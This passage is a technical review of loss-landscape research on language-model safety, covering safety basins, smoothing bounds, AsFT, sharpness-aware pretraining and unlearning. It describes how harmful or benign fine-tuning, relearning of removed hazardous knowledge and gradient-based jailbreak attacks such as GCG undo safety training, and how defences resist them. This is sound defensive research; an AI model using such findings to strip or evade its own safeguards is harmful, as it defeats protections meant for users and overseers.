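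Peng and colleagues nevertheless propose using random directions to predict the risk of fine-tuning. Their score, VISAGE, averages 100 minus the attack success rate over random weight changes of up to half of each layer's norm. LLaMA2 scored higher than Vicuna (85.32 versus 73.26) and was also slightly safer after both were fine-tuned on the same number of harmful examples.

Two models are too few to establish a predictor, and both became unsafe after training on 100 harmful examples, with attack success rates of 95.4% and 96.7%. VISAGE also depends on how safe the model was to begin with, not just on flatness. Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered an earlier Mistral model's score from 74.11 to 20.78 without changing its weights.

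### Basins and cliffs

*Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from safety to other abilities. It found that pre-training creates a basin of basic capabilities, and that fine-tuning creates basins inside it for specific abilities such as mathematics, coding and safety. Models perform almost identically within a basin and lose the corresponding ability outside it.

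Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety because LLaMA2's scores on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed gradually as the weights moved, with no sharp edge. Three subjects and one model are weak evidence for such a general claim.

Another experiment supports the view that knowledge also survives random weight changes. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies how to make models forget selected knowledge, reports a control test that added random noise to the weights of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The noise moved the weights a distance of about 404, but accuracy on the selected knowledge fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. The model scored 74.0% on MMLU after the noise was added, compared with 66.8% after an edit that was designed to remove knowledge and moved the weights a similar distance, 443.

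Chen and colleagues found no comparable basin along the worst direction, where performance drops abruptly. They report in the revised version of the paper, *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2026), that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in nearly the worst direction, which would explain why it does so much damage over a short distance.

Chen and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning should preserve earlier abilities if it stays inside the basin. They compare how far fine-tuning runs move the weights with a basin length of 251, the typical length of noise with σ = 0.003 on 7 billion weights. The comparison supports their argument only if the model tolerates the fine-tuning direction about as well as a random one.

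Fine-tuning on harmless data can move a model in a sharp direction, for reasons that depend on the data. *LoX* (2025) plots the safety of an aligned LLaMA-2-7B along directions taken from fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model sat in a narrow valley, and ordinary fine-tuning could take it out of the safe region. A model can have a wide basin in random directions and still have a narrow valley along a fine-tuning direction, because a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any particular fine-tuning direction.

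### Why scores can stay flat while likelihood changes

A benchmark score can form a basin even when the loss does not. The loss depends on the probability a model gives to each correct token (a word or part of a word) and changes smoothly with the weights. If the model always writes the most probable token, its answer changes only when a different token becomes the most probable.

Suppose a model can begin its answer with either a refusal or a harmful instruction, and gives the refusal a probability of 0.9. A change to the weights lowers this to 0.6. The loss on the refusal rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the model still refuses. A further change lowers the probability to 0.49, which raises the loss only to 0.71, and the model now complies.

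Long answers can make the edge steeper, because a modest rise in errors per token can cause a sudden collapse in the share of correct answers. If an answer needs 200 correct tokens and any error ruins it, a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time succeeds on 98% of questions. At 99.9% per token, it succeeds on 82%, and at 99%, on only 13%. This calculation treats errors as independent, but real models can sometimes recover from a bad token.

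A developer who records only whether a model refuses therefore can't tell a model near the centre of a basin from one near its edge. The probability of refusal could fall a lot during one round of fine-tuning without changing any answers, and a small displacement in the next round might then cause failure. Measuring that probability as well would give an earlier warning.

### A guarantee from random noise

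Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that applies to every direction, including the worst. It uses randomized smoothing, a technique that researchers had developed to certify image classifiers against altered inputs. Let S(w) be a score between 0 and 1 for a model with weights w. The smoothed score is its average when Gaussian noise e, with standard deviation σ, changes every weight:

S̄(w) = average over e of S(w + e)

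If fine-tuning moves the weights by d, the bound is

S̄(w + d) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(S̄(w)) − ‖d‖/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The argument goes as follows.

1. Write p for the smoothed score before fine-tuning. The noisy weights form a Gaussian cloud around w, over which the score averages p. After fine-tuning, an identical cloud surrounds w + d.
2. Consider every possible score function that averages p over the first cloud, and look for the one with the lowest average over the second. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, this function equals 1 at the points most characteristic of the first cloud relative to the second, and 0 elsewhere.
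3. Because the clouds have the same shape, a flat boundary perpendicular to d separates the two sets of points. The boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from w in the direction of d if the side that scores 1 is to contain a share p of the first cloud.
4. Moving the cloud by d reduces this distance by ‖d‖. The share that still scores 1 is the right-hand side of the bound, and no other score function can do worse.

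Suppose σ is 0.003 and the smoothed safety score is 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the score is guaranteed to stay above 0.5 only if the weights move a distance of less than 0.003 × 1.28 ≈ 0.0038. But the random noise, spread over about 7.6 billion weights, has a length near 260. The model therefore tolerates random changes about 68,000 times longer than the changes the guarantee covers.

The two lengths differ so much because noise of length 260 has a typical component of only 0.003 along any one direction. Testing a model with noise therefore gives little information about what happens further along a particular direction. The bound must hold even if the score depends only on movement along d and drops to zero just beyond the range the noise covers.

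Raising the smoothed score from 0.9 to 0.999 extends the guarantee only from a distance of 0.0038 to 0.0093. Even rounding can move the weights much further. If typical weights are around 0.02, converting them from a 32-bit format to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, moves the whole set of weights by a distance of roughly 3.

The paper by Chen and colleagues gives inconsistent figures for this part of the work. One appendix gives σ as 0.03, and a table lists a guaranteed radius of 0.01. Changing σ would not change the ratio of the noise's length to the guaranteed radius, because both grow in proportion to σ.

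The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed score. A developer normally deploys the fine-tuned weights without noise, and those exact weights could be unsafe even if most nearby weights are safe. If the developer added noise to each copy of the model, the bound would apply to the average safety of the copies, not to any one copy.

The proof works for any score between 0 and 1, so it could also cover robust accuracy. But that would require running a new attack for every random change to the weights, and the guaranteed distance would be just as short.

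### AsFT and the alignment direction

If safety survives much larger changes in some directions than in others, a developer could restrict fine-tuning to the safer directions. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defined an alignment direction as the weights of a chat model minus the weights of its base model, which has not been through safety training. They measured how far the weights could move along this direction, and along directions found by harmful fine-tuning, before the model stopped being safe.

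| Model | Safe distance along the alignment direction | Safe distance along the harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

The basin was between 13 and 67 times as wide along the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues therefore describe it as a narrow safety basin. Their method, AsFT, splits each weight update into a part along the alignment direction and a part perpendicular to it, and penalizes the second:

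training loss = task loss + λ‖perpendicular part of the update‖²

The main experiments used LoRA to fine-tune chat models on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The next table gives results, in percentages, for AG News, which involves sorting news articles by topic. Safe LoRA is an earlier method that projects the finished update onto directions associated with safety.

| Model | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, Safe LoRA | Harmful answers, AsFT | Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Task accuracy, Safe LoRA | Task accuracy, AsFT |
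|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 81.2 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 92.3 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 49.2 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 90.3 | 85.5 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.0 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 88.3 | 84.7 | 86.6 |

AsFT produced the fewest harmful answers on all four models and was more accurate than Safe LoRA on each. It also reduced harmful answers on other tasks. On GSM8K, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers fell from 56.0% to 14.4%, and its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 26.0%. On AG News, with 20% of the training examples harmful, the rate fell from 46.8% to 6.0%.

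These results show that the penalty helps, but why it helps is less certain. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.00063, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. Both angles are within half a degree of 90. Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate large random changes, so being perpendicular to the alignment direction cannot by itself make an update harmful.

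The penalty may also work mainly by keeping the weights close to where they started. If the alignment direction is a single vector, a cosine of 0.00063 means that only about 0.00004% of a harmful update's squared length lies along it. Penalizing the perpendicular part is then almost the same as penalizing the whole update. Comparing AsFT with a plain penalty on ‖d‖² would test this, but the six methods Yang and colleagues compare it with do not include one.

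Their ablation does not separate the two explanations. Penalizing the part of the update along the alignment direction left harmful answers common, as one would expect if that part were tiny. They also tried a version for developers without access to the base model. It uses harmful data to find harmful directions and steers fine-tuning away from them. Across five training-set sizes, it averaged 9.0% harmful answers, compared with 3.2% for standard AsFT and 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

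In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) challenge the broader idea that safety occupies its own set of directions. For five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which the weights changed from base to aligned. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions.

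Updates restricted to the alignment directions generally had more effect than updates of the same size in random directions, whatever the training data. They made the mathematics models better at mathematics and the harmful models more harmful. The differences were sometimes small. With three-quarters of the directions kept, Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.56 for random directions.

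Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on mathematics data with 20% harmful examples and removed the alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, so the researchers conclude that these directions affect behaviour in general, not just safety.

This does not directly contradict the widths that Yang and colleagues measured, because a model can be safe along one line and unsafe elsewhere in a larger set of directions that includes that line. *LoX* also supports a wide basin along that line, because moving the model further in the direction of its safety training took it to a flatter region, where the same ordinary fine-tuning no longer made it unsafe. But Ponkshe and colleagues' findings are evidence against treating every perpendicular update as a threat and every update within the alignment directions as safe.

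### Resistance to adversarial prompts

Few of these experiments test adversarial prompts, the closest counterpart in language models to altered images. Peng and colleagues tested existing jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training) on models with randomly changed weights. They had only six prompts for LLaMA2, and four of them worked on the original model. Small random changes to the weights made jailbreaks much less effective on both LLaMA2 and Vicuna.

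The attacks were tailored to the original weights, so they can make the moved model look more robust than it is, as stored adversarial images can. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design prompts to work on the original model and several moved copies at once.

Yang and colleagues report that AsFT models remained resistant to two jailbreak methods after fine-tuning, but the paper gives no figures. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) provide more detailed evidence in *Accidental Vulnerability*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on six datasets and attacked the resulting models with GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ, which all use gradients to search for effective prompts. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

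| Fine-tuning data | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.8 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 18.8 |
| General instructions | 16.3 | 23.8 | 21.3 | 20.4 |
| Engineering | 15.0 | 23.8 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| Legal | 18.8 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.8 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| Harmful, first dataset | 35.0 | 50.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Harmful, second dataset | 56.3 | 70.0 | 58.8 | 61.7 |

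Harmful data greatly increased the success of all three attacks, while the model's MMLU score fell by less than 1.5 points. The other datasets had small effects, and the largest increase among them was 5 points. The rates are consistent with a test of 80 prompts, in which case 5 points would be four prompts.

A higher attack success rate does not necessarily mean that the model became easier to trick. A model trained on harmful answers may comply with a plain request, and the attack then counts as a success even though it wasn't needed. Measuring resistance to adversarial prompts separately would require testing the attack only on requests that the fine-tuned model still refuses when asked plainly.

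Pandey and colleagues did not measure sharpness. Peng and colleagues varied the weights systematically but kept the prompts fixed. No study appears to have designed new adversarial prompts at each weight setting along random, fine-tuning and worst-case directions. Chen and colleagues argue that a wide basin guarantees robustness to input perturbations, but such guarantees apply to small changes, and an attacker can add or replace many words.

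## Flattening a model before it is fine-tuned

Peng et al. and Chen et al. measured how much change a finished language model could tolerate. A developer who controls the original training could try to make the model more tolerant of change before anyone fine-tunes it. How well this works may depend on the purpose of the later training. Ordinary fine-tuning damages old abilities by accident, whereas someone trying to restore knowledge the developer removed will move the weights in whatever direction restores it.

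The effect also depends on which loss the developer flattens. A flat clean loss should protect performance on ordinary text. A flat forget loss, which is low when a model has lost some chosen knowledge, should keep that knowledge from returning. The robust loss is a different loss from both, and the closest evidence on flattening it is Zhu and colleagues' mixed results with RiFT on classifiers trained with AWP.

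### Pretraining for less forgetting

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained small language models from scratch. The models had 20, 60 or 150 million weights, and each learned from between 4 and 192 billion tokens of web text. The researchers tried three changes to the usual recipe, all meant to flatten the clean loss on this text:

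- adding SAM, with a radius of 0.05, to the standard AdamW optimizer
- raising the peak learning rate
- shortening annealing, the final phase in which the learning rate falls

The learning-rate changes are based on Cohen and colleagues' finding that sharpness tends to settle near 2 divided by the learning rate. This ceiling is about 6,700 at a rate of 0.0003 and about 670 at 0.003. It rises again as the learning rate falls during annealing, so a shorter annealing phase gives the weights less time to reach sharper regions. The ceiling is not exact for AdamW on small batches, so it is only a reason to try these recipes.

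Watts and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on code, mathematics, general instructions or music, using at most 10 million tokens. They measured learning by the loss on the new data and forgetting by the rise in the pretraining loss. A higher fine-tuning rate usually increases both learning and forgetting, so they tried many rates and compared models that had learned equally well.

SAM helped most clearly in a model with 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on StarCoder, a code dataset, raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 when the model had been trained with AdamW but only 0.1 with SAM. SAM helped least on Tülu-3, an instruction dataset, probably because it resembles the pretraining text. SAM reduced forgetting even though its models were no better than AdamW's before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

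SAM's advantage on StarCoder grew with longer pretraining, because AdamW models became easier to damage the longer they trained. When Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss, those trained with SAM still forgot less, which suggests that SAM does not help simply by learning more slowly, as early stopping would.

Both learning-rate changes also helped. A peak rate of 0.0003 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the trade-off between learning and forgetting kept improving up to 0.003, the highest rate tried. Annealing over 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the trade-off was best at 5%, the shortest phase tried.

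These results make the case for SAM less clear. In the main comparison, AdamW uses the learning rate that minimizes its pretraining loss, so the comparison does not show how much SAM would add to the benefit of raising that rate. Raising the rate requires no extra computation, but SAM roughly doubles the computation per step. Watts and colleagues reduced the extra computation by using SAM only during annealing, the last 10% of training, which kept much of the benefit and added only about 10% to the total computation.

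### A model with a billion weights

Applying SAM late in training also worked on a larger model. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, an open model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either AdamW or SAM. The two versions scored almost the same on ten benchmarks, averaging 43.2 and 42.9.

They fine-tuned both versions to about the same loss on the new data and measured how far the benchmark average fell. With SAM, it fell 31% less after training on MetaMath, 22% less on StackMathQA (both are mathematics datasets), and 35% less on Tülu-3. The paper is inconsistent about MusicPile, a music dataset. The results section includes it among the improvements, but the conclusion reports no gain.

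The researchers also compressed the weights to four bits each, which changes them without any training. The AdamW version's average score fell to 38.9 and the SAM version's to 40.6. SAM's drop was 40% smaller when both were measured from AdamW's starting average of 43.2. About 80% of the difference between the compressed models came from the mathematics test GSM8K, where AdamW's score fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and SAM's from 42.5 to 35.2. The average drop on the other nine benchmarks, also measured from AdamW's starting scores, was 2.3 points with AdamW and 1.9 with SAM.

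### Testing the second-order estimate

Watts and colleagues justified their recipes with the second-order estimate ½dᵀHd, applied to the pretraining loss. This reasoning assumes that the estimate is accurate at the distances fine-tuning covers and that the recipes reduce curvature in the direction of fine-tuning. They tested both assumptions on the 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on StarCoder.

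The accuracy assumption held only partly. The estimate was close for models with short pretraining and for low fine-tuning rates. Elsewhere it was usually too high, and the error grew with longer pretraining and higher fine-tuning rates. The estimate was more accurate for SAM models than for AdamW models, and among AdamW models it was most accurate at high peak learning rates. It was therefore least reliable for the models that forgot most easily.

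Cross-entropy may explain some of the overestimates. Suppose a classifier is trained on the same input twice, with opposite labels. The average loss is lowest when it gives each label a probability of 0.5. If a weight change then shifts the difference between the two class scores by x, the average loss rises by ln cosh(x/2), while the second-order estimate of the rise is x²/8. At x = 1, the loss rises by 0.120 and the estimate is 0.125. At x = 10, the loss rises by 4.3 and the estimate is 12.5, because the loss grows almost linearly when x is large, while the estimate grows quadratically.

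Watts and colleagues treat the estimate as a rough upper bound on forgetting, and argue that lowering it should therefore reduce forgetting. A loose bound gives only weak support for this. If the actual rise in loss was 0.5, lowering the estimate from 4 to 2 might not change that rise.

The evidence for lower curvature was better. At a fine-tuning rate of 0.0004, SAM models had lower curvature (dᵀHd/‖d‖²) than AdamW models at every length of pretraining, and their curvature increased more slowly as pretraining continued. Raising AdamW's peak learning rate also steadily lowered curvature.

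The displacement d differs between models, so the measurement depends on the fine-tuning run as well as the model. Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM works by flattening the loss in the fine-tuning direction, not by shortening the displacement. Lower curvature alone is not enough to support this conclusion, because the displacement could also have become shorter.

Their experiments measured next-token loss and benchmark scores. They did not test whether the models kept refusing harmful requests or resisted adversarial prompts.

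### Averaging over random noise

Where SAM prepares a model for the worst nearby weight change, Chen and colleagues prepared one for random changes. Their Gaussian-augmented optimizer (GO) minimizes

average over e of L(w + e)

where L is the clean loss and e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every weight. For small σ, this is about L(w) + ½σ²Tr(H), so GO penalizes average-case sharpness.

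At each step, GO adds fresh noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy weights and uses it to update the original weights. Each step needs only one backward pass.

Chen and colleagues tested GO on a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. After 300,000 training steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the loss was 2.97 with GO and 2.94 with AdamW. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions raised these losses to 3.37 and 3.49, an increase of 0.40 with GO and 0.55 with AdamW. The two models learned Alpaca at nearly the same rate.

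They compared GO with SAM in shorter runs of 40,000 steps. The table shows the OpenWebText loss at several distances of fine-tuning on mathematics and on C4, another collection of web text. The distances are total lengths, calculated from the paper's per-weight figures.

| Fine-tuning data | Pretraining method | Distance 0 | Distance 0.6 | Distance 1.1 | Distance 2.3 | Distance 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
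| C4 | AdamW | 3.05 | 3.51 | 4.90 | 7.13 | 8.53 |
| C4 | SAM, radius 1.0 | 3.08 | 3.10 | 3.26 | 4.47 | 8.26 |
| C4 | GO, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.15 | 3.37 | 4.55 | 6.69 |
| Mathematics | AdamW | 3.05 | 3.39 | 4.27 | 5.99 | 7.64 |
| Mathematics | SAM, radius 1.0 | 3.08 | 3.10 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 5.88 |
| Mathematics | GO, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.29 | 3.56 | 4.57 |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that GO is better at preventing forgetting holds only at the longer distances. SAM led to less forgetting at the shorter ones, and fine-tuning on code gave the same pattern. By the time GO did better than SAM, the loss had already risen by about half a point or more, which is a lot of damage. For comparison, a GPT-2 model that gave all of its roughly 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8. On C4, SAM's advantage over AdamW nearly disappeared at a distance of 3.9, while GO's remained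 large.

The radius also mattered. With a radius of 0.1, SAM beat AdamW at a distance of 0.6 on C4 but was worse from 1.1 onwards.

Chen and colleagues argue that random noise gives an empirical upper bound on the harm from benign fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. The bound fails in their own results when the distances are equal. Noise of length about 56 raised the AdamW model's loss from 3.05 to 3.07, while fine-tuning on C4 raised it to 8.53 at a distance of only 3.9.

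Tolerance of random weight changes did not always predict the ranking either. A model trained with continuous dropout, which multiplies the network's internal activations by random noise, tolerated large random weight changes about as well as the SAM model. But fine-tuning on C4 did more damage to it than to the AdamW model at every distance tested, and its loss reached 10.42 at a distance of 3.9. GO may prevent forgetting for reasons that a test with random noise only partly captures.

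### Keeping removed knowledge out

Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The result is often fragile, because a short run of fine-tuning on a few examples of the removed material can bring the knowledge back. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used SAM to make this harder. Their objective is

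min over w of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of F(w + v) + λK(w) ]

F is the forget loss, K is the loss on text whose content the model should keep, and λ sets the balance between them. The perturbation v represents an attempt to restore the knowledge, which would raise F. The method evaluates only F at the perturbed weights, so it flattens F but not K. Each step uses SAM's usual gradient for F and adds λ times the gradient of K at the original weights.

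To first order, this minimizes F(w) + ρ‖∇F(w)‖ along with the usual λK(w), so it penalizes the slope of the forget loss. Fan and colleagues argue that training also drives the curvature along the gradient to zero. That does not follow, because a stationary point only requires the gradient of F, the curvature term and the gradient of λK to sum to zero.

They also tried four other ways to smooth the forget loss. One averages it over random weight noise, as GO does with the clean loss. A gradient penalty adds ρ‖∇F‖ to the loss directly, and a curvature penalty penalizes changes in the gradient after a small step along it. Weight averaging averages the weights from several points in the run.

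### How long the protection lasted

The main test used Zephyr-7B-beta, a chat model with about 7 billion weights, and the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The basic unlearning method was negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to treat the unwanted text as an example of what not to produce. Fan and colleagues then retrained each model on 20, 40 or 60 samples of that text for one epoch, or on 20 samples for two or three epochs.

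The table converts their scores to percent accuracy. Lower accuracy on the biology questions means better unlearning, and guessing would give 25%. The MMLU column shows general knowledge before retraining, where higher is better.

| Method | MMLU | Biology, before retraining | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, 2 epochs | 20 samples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 44 | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 60 | 63 |
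| With SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 37 | 41 |
| With random noise | 41 | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 54 | 58 |
| With curvature penalty | 43 | 25 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 41 | 48 |
| With gradient penalty | 45 | 27 | 39 | 56 | 57 | 42 | 57 |
| With weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 39 | 57 |

Without smoothing, 40 samples or a second epoch restored nearly all the knowledge. SAM protected best overall, but its advantage over plain NPO shrank from 13 points with 20 samples to 8 points with 60. Repeating the same 20 samples was less effective against SAM, but accuracy still rose from 30% to 37% and then 41%. Fan and colleagues stopped at three epochs, before accuracy had clearly levelled off.

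SAM's radius was only 0.01 for all the weights together. Chen and colleagues found that the weights moved 0.071 after fine-tuning a Qwen model of similar size on harmful examples at a very low learning rate, and 3.14 after one run on Alpaca. Fine-tuning can therefore easily move the weights outside the region the objective covers, where any protection depends on the loss staying low.

Random noise did worse than SAM here, although GO beat SAM at long distances in the GPT-2 test. The results may differ because retraining on the removed material follows the slope of the forget loss much more closely than ordinary fine-tuning does. SAM would then help more, since it prepares the model for the worst direction rather than the average one.

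SAM's benefit also depended on the unlearning method. With GradDiff, which raises the model's prediction loss on the unwanted text, SAM lowered accuracy after retraining on 20 samples from 55% to 35%. With RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of that text, SAM lowered it only from 61% to 58%. RMU changes three of the model's 32 layers, while the retraining could change all of them. Fan and colleagues found that perturbing more layers during unlearning gave better protection. Although RMU gained the least from SAM, it also did the least damage to the rest of the model, and its 57% score on MMLU was higher than NPO's.

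The protection was weaker on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. NPO reduced word-for-word recall of the Harry Potter books from 99.6 to 0, with or without SAM. Retraining brought it back to 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it. For BBC news articles, the scores after retraining were 56.6 without SAM and 51.5 with it, compared with 58.3 for the original model.

Choosing the radius involved a trade-off. On the book data, a radius of 0.001 gave no protection against word-for-word recall, which returned to 70.9. A radius of 0.1 limited recall to 53.0, but the score for knowledge the model should have kept fell from 35.5 to 23.9.

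Retraining on unrelated data could also restore some removed knowledge. Fan and colleagues tried 60 examples of news, school mathematics or film reviews, and the SAM model kept more of its unlearning in each case. SAM and random noise also preserved unlearning against adversarial prompts, which brought back much of the knowledge in the plain NPO model. However, in one published example, the SAM model answered a biology question with a repeated letter, both with and without the adversarial prompt. It may have resisted the prompts partly because it could not give any sensible answer on the subject.

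### Unlearning in image classifiers

In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) applied SAM to ResNet-50 classifiers that had to forget selected training images. Comparing three of their methods shows how much the result depends on what SAM flattens.

NegGrad lowers the loss on the images to keep and raises it on the images to forget, and SAM flattens this combined objective. The random-label method trains on all the images but replaces the labels of the images to forget with random ones, so SAM flattens the loss on this altered dataset. Sharp MinMax divides the weights into two groups. For one group, it uses SAM to flatten the loss on the images to keep, and for the other, it sharpens the forgetting objective.

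Tang and Khanna then retrained the CIFAR-100 models on all the forgotten images for one epoch. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models regained on those images. ASAM is a version of SAM that adapts the perturbation to the size of each weight.

| Unlearning method | Retraining rate 0.002 | Retraining rate 0.003 | Retraining rate 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | 8.6 | 11.2 | 12.8 |
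| NegGrad with ASAM | 8.5 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Random labels | 7.1 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| Random labels with ASAM | 6.2 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| Sharp MinMax | 13.1 | 15.6 | 16.1 |
| Sharp MinMax with ASAM | 8.3 | 10.7 | 12.7 |

ASAM made almost no difference to NegGrad and was slightly harmful at the highest rate, although Tang and Khanna describe sharpness-aware unlearning as consistently more resilient. ASAM helped Sharp MinMax most, partly because Sharp MinMax was so much less resistant without it. Even with ASAM, Sharp MinMax was only about as resistant as plain NegGrad, and that gain fell from 4.8 points at the lowest rate to 3.4 at the highest.

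The averages cover three sets of forgotten images, which differ in how strongly the original model had memorized them. Both NegGrad and Sharp MinMax still classified about 98% of the least memorized images correctly before retraining, so they had almost no accuracy to regain. Including that set makes the differences between methods look smaller. Retraining also lasted only one epoch, so the test does not show whether longer retraining would remove the remaining gains.

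Using ASAM in the original training, before any unlearning, made the models regain more accuracy on the forgotten images in 17 of the 18 comparisons. With plain NegGrad at the lowest rate, for example, the gain rose from 8.6 to 10.3 points. One explanation is that the original training flattened the loss on all the images, including those the model would later have to forget. The flatness that helped Watts and colleagues' models keep their abilities could also make unwanted knowledge harder to remove permanently.

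## Harmless training data that weakens safety behaviour

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make a chat model stop refusing harmful requests, even if none of the training examples is harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from the Alpaca instruction set. The model then answered 75.4% of plainly worded harmful requests, up from 6.2% before the training.

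This is puzzling because work on safety basins found that language models stay safe under large random weight changes. If refusals depend on only a few directions among billions, the gradient of an unrelated task should be almost perpendicular to them, and following it should do little harm. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gradient may well start out perpendicular but does not stay so, because the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can bend the path towards the directions on which safety depends.

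### The Fisher information matrix

Springer and colleagues measure the loss of safety by how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of the original aligned model. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The original weights are therefore a minimum, the slope there is zero, and for a small displacement d

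safety loss ≈ ½ dᵀFd

F is the Fisher information matrix. Write s for the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the log-probability of a response. Then

F = average of ssᵀ

over safety-related prompts and the responses the model itself would give. For a direction u of length 1, uᵀFu is the average squared rate at which the log-probability changes as the weights move along u. F takes the place of the Hessian in the second-order estimate of fine-tuning damage, and its large eigenvalues mark the directions in which safety is sharp.

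This loss is not a refusal rate, and it is not a robust loss either, because it involves no search for adversarial prompts.

### Three conditions for drift

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights, H the Hessian of that loss, and P the projection onto the sharp directions of F. Springer and colleagues assume the following.

1. Safety is concentrated in a few sharp directions. The eigenvalues of F are large there and add up to almost nothing elsewhere.
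2. The initial overlap is small, so Pg is close to zero.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path towards the sharp directions. Formally, ‖F^½PHg‖ is at least some positive number γ.

They treat fine-tuning as continuous gradient descent, in which the weights move with velocity −g. As the weights move, the gradient changes at a rate of H times the velocity, or −Hg, so the path has an acceleration of +Hg. After a short time t, the displacement is

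d ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

The first term contributes almost nothing in the sharp directions, because Pg is close to zero. What remains there is ½t²PHg, which grows with the square of training time. Putting this into ½dᵀFd squares it again:

safety loss ≈ ⅛ ‖F^½PHg‖² t⁴ ≥ ⅛ γ²t⁴

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the displacement into the sharp directions by 4 and the safety loss by 16. A tenth of the way through the run, the safety loss would be a ten-thousandth of its final value.

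If the initial overlap is small but not zero, it adds a displacement proportional to t and a loss proportional to t². This t² term dominates at first, and the fourth-power growth appears only later.

### Drift in a network with two weights

The network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ starts at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The new task is to output 1 for an input of 1, with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Suppose safety requires w₂ to stay at 1, with a safety loss of 50(w₂ − 1)².

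At the start, the fine-tuning gradient has no w₂ component, so it is exactly perpendicular to the sharp direction. But w₂ changes at a rate of (1 − w₁w₂)w₁, which becomes positive as soon as w₁ does. Early in training, at time t, w₁ is about t and w₂ is about 1 + t²/2, so the safety loss is about 12.5t⁴.

Training ends at about w₁ = 0.79 and w₂ = 1.27, with a safety loss of 3.7. The weights (1, 1) would have solved the task equally well with no safety loss. Gradient descent does not reach them because changing both weights reduces the task loss faster.

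### How far the proof reaches

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable under their conditions, but their proof does not establish this. It uses a quadratic estimate of the safety loss, which has an error of order t³. The proof then drops that error but keeps a term of order t⁴, which is smaller than t³ when t is small.

Changing the safety loss in the example to 50(w₂ − √(1 + w₁²))² leaves its Fisher matrix at the starting weights the same, and all three conditions still hold. But gradient descent now follows the floor of a curved valley, and the safety loss stays at zero. This objection does not affect the squared growth of the displacement, but the fourth-power growth of the loss is what one would expect if the valley is straight.

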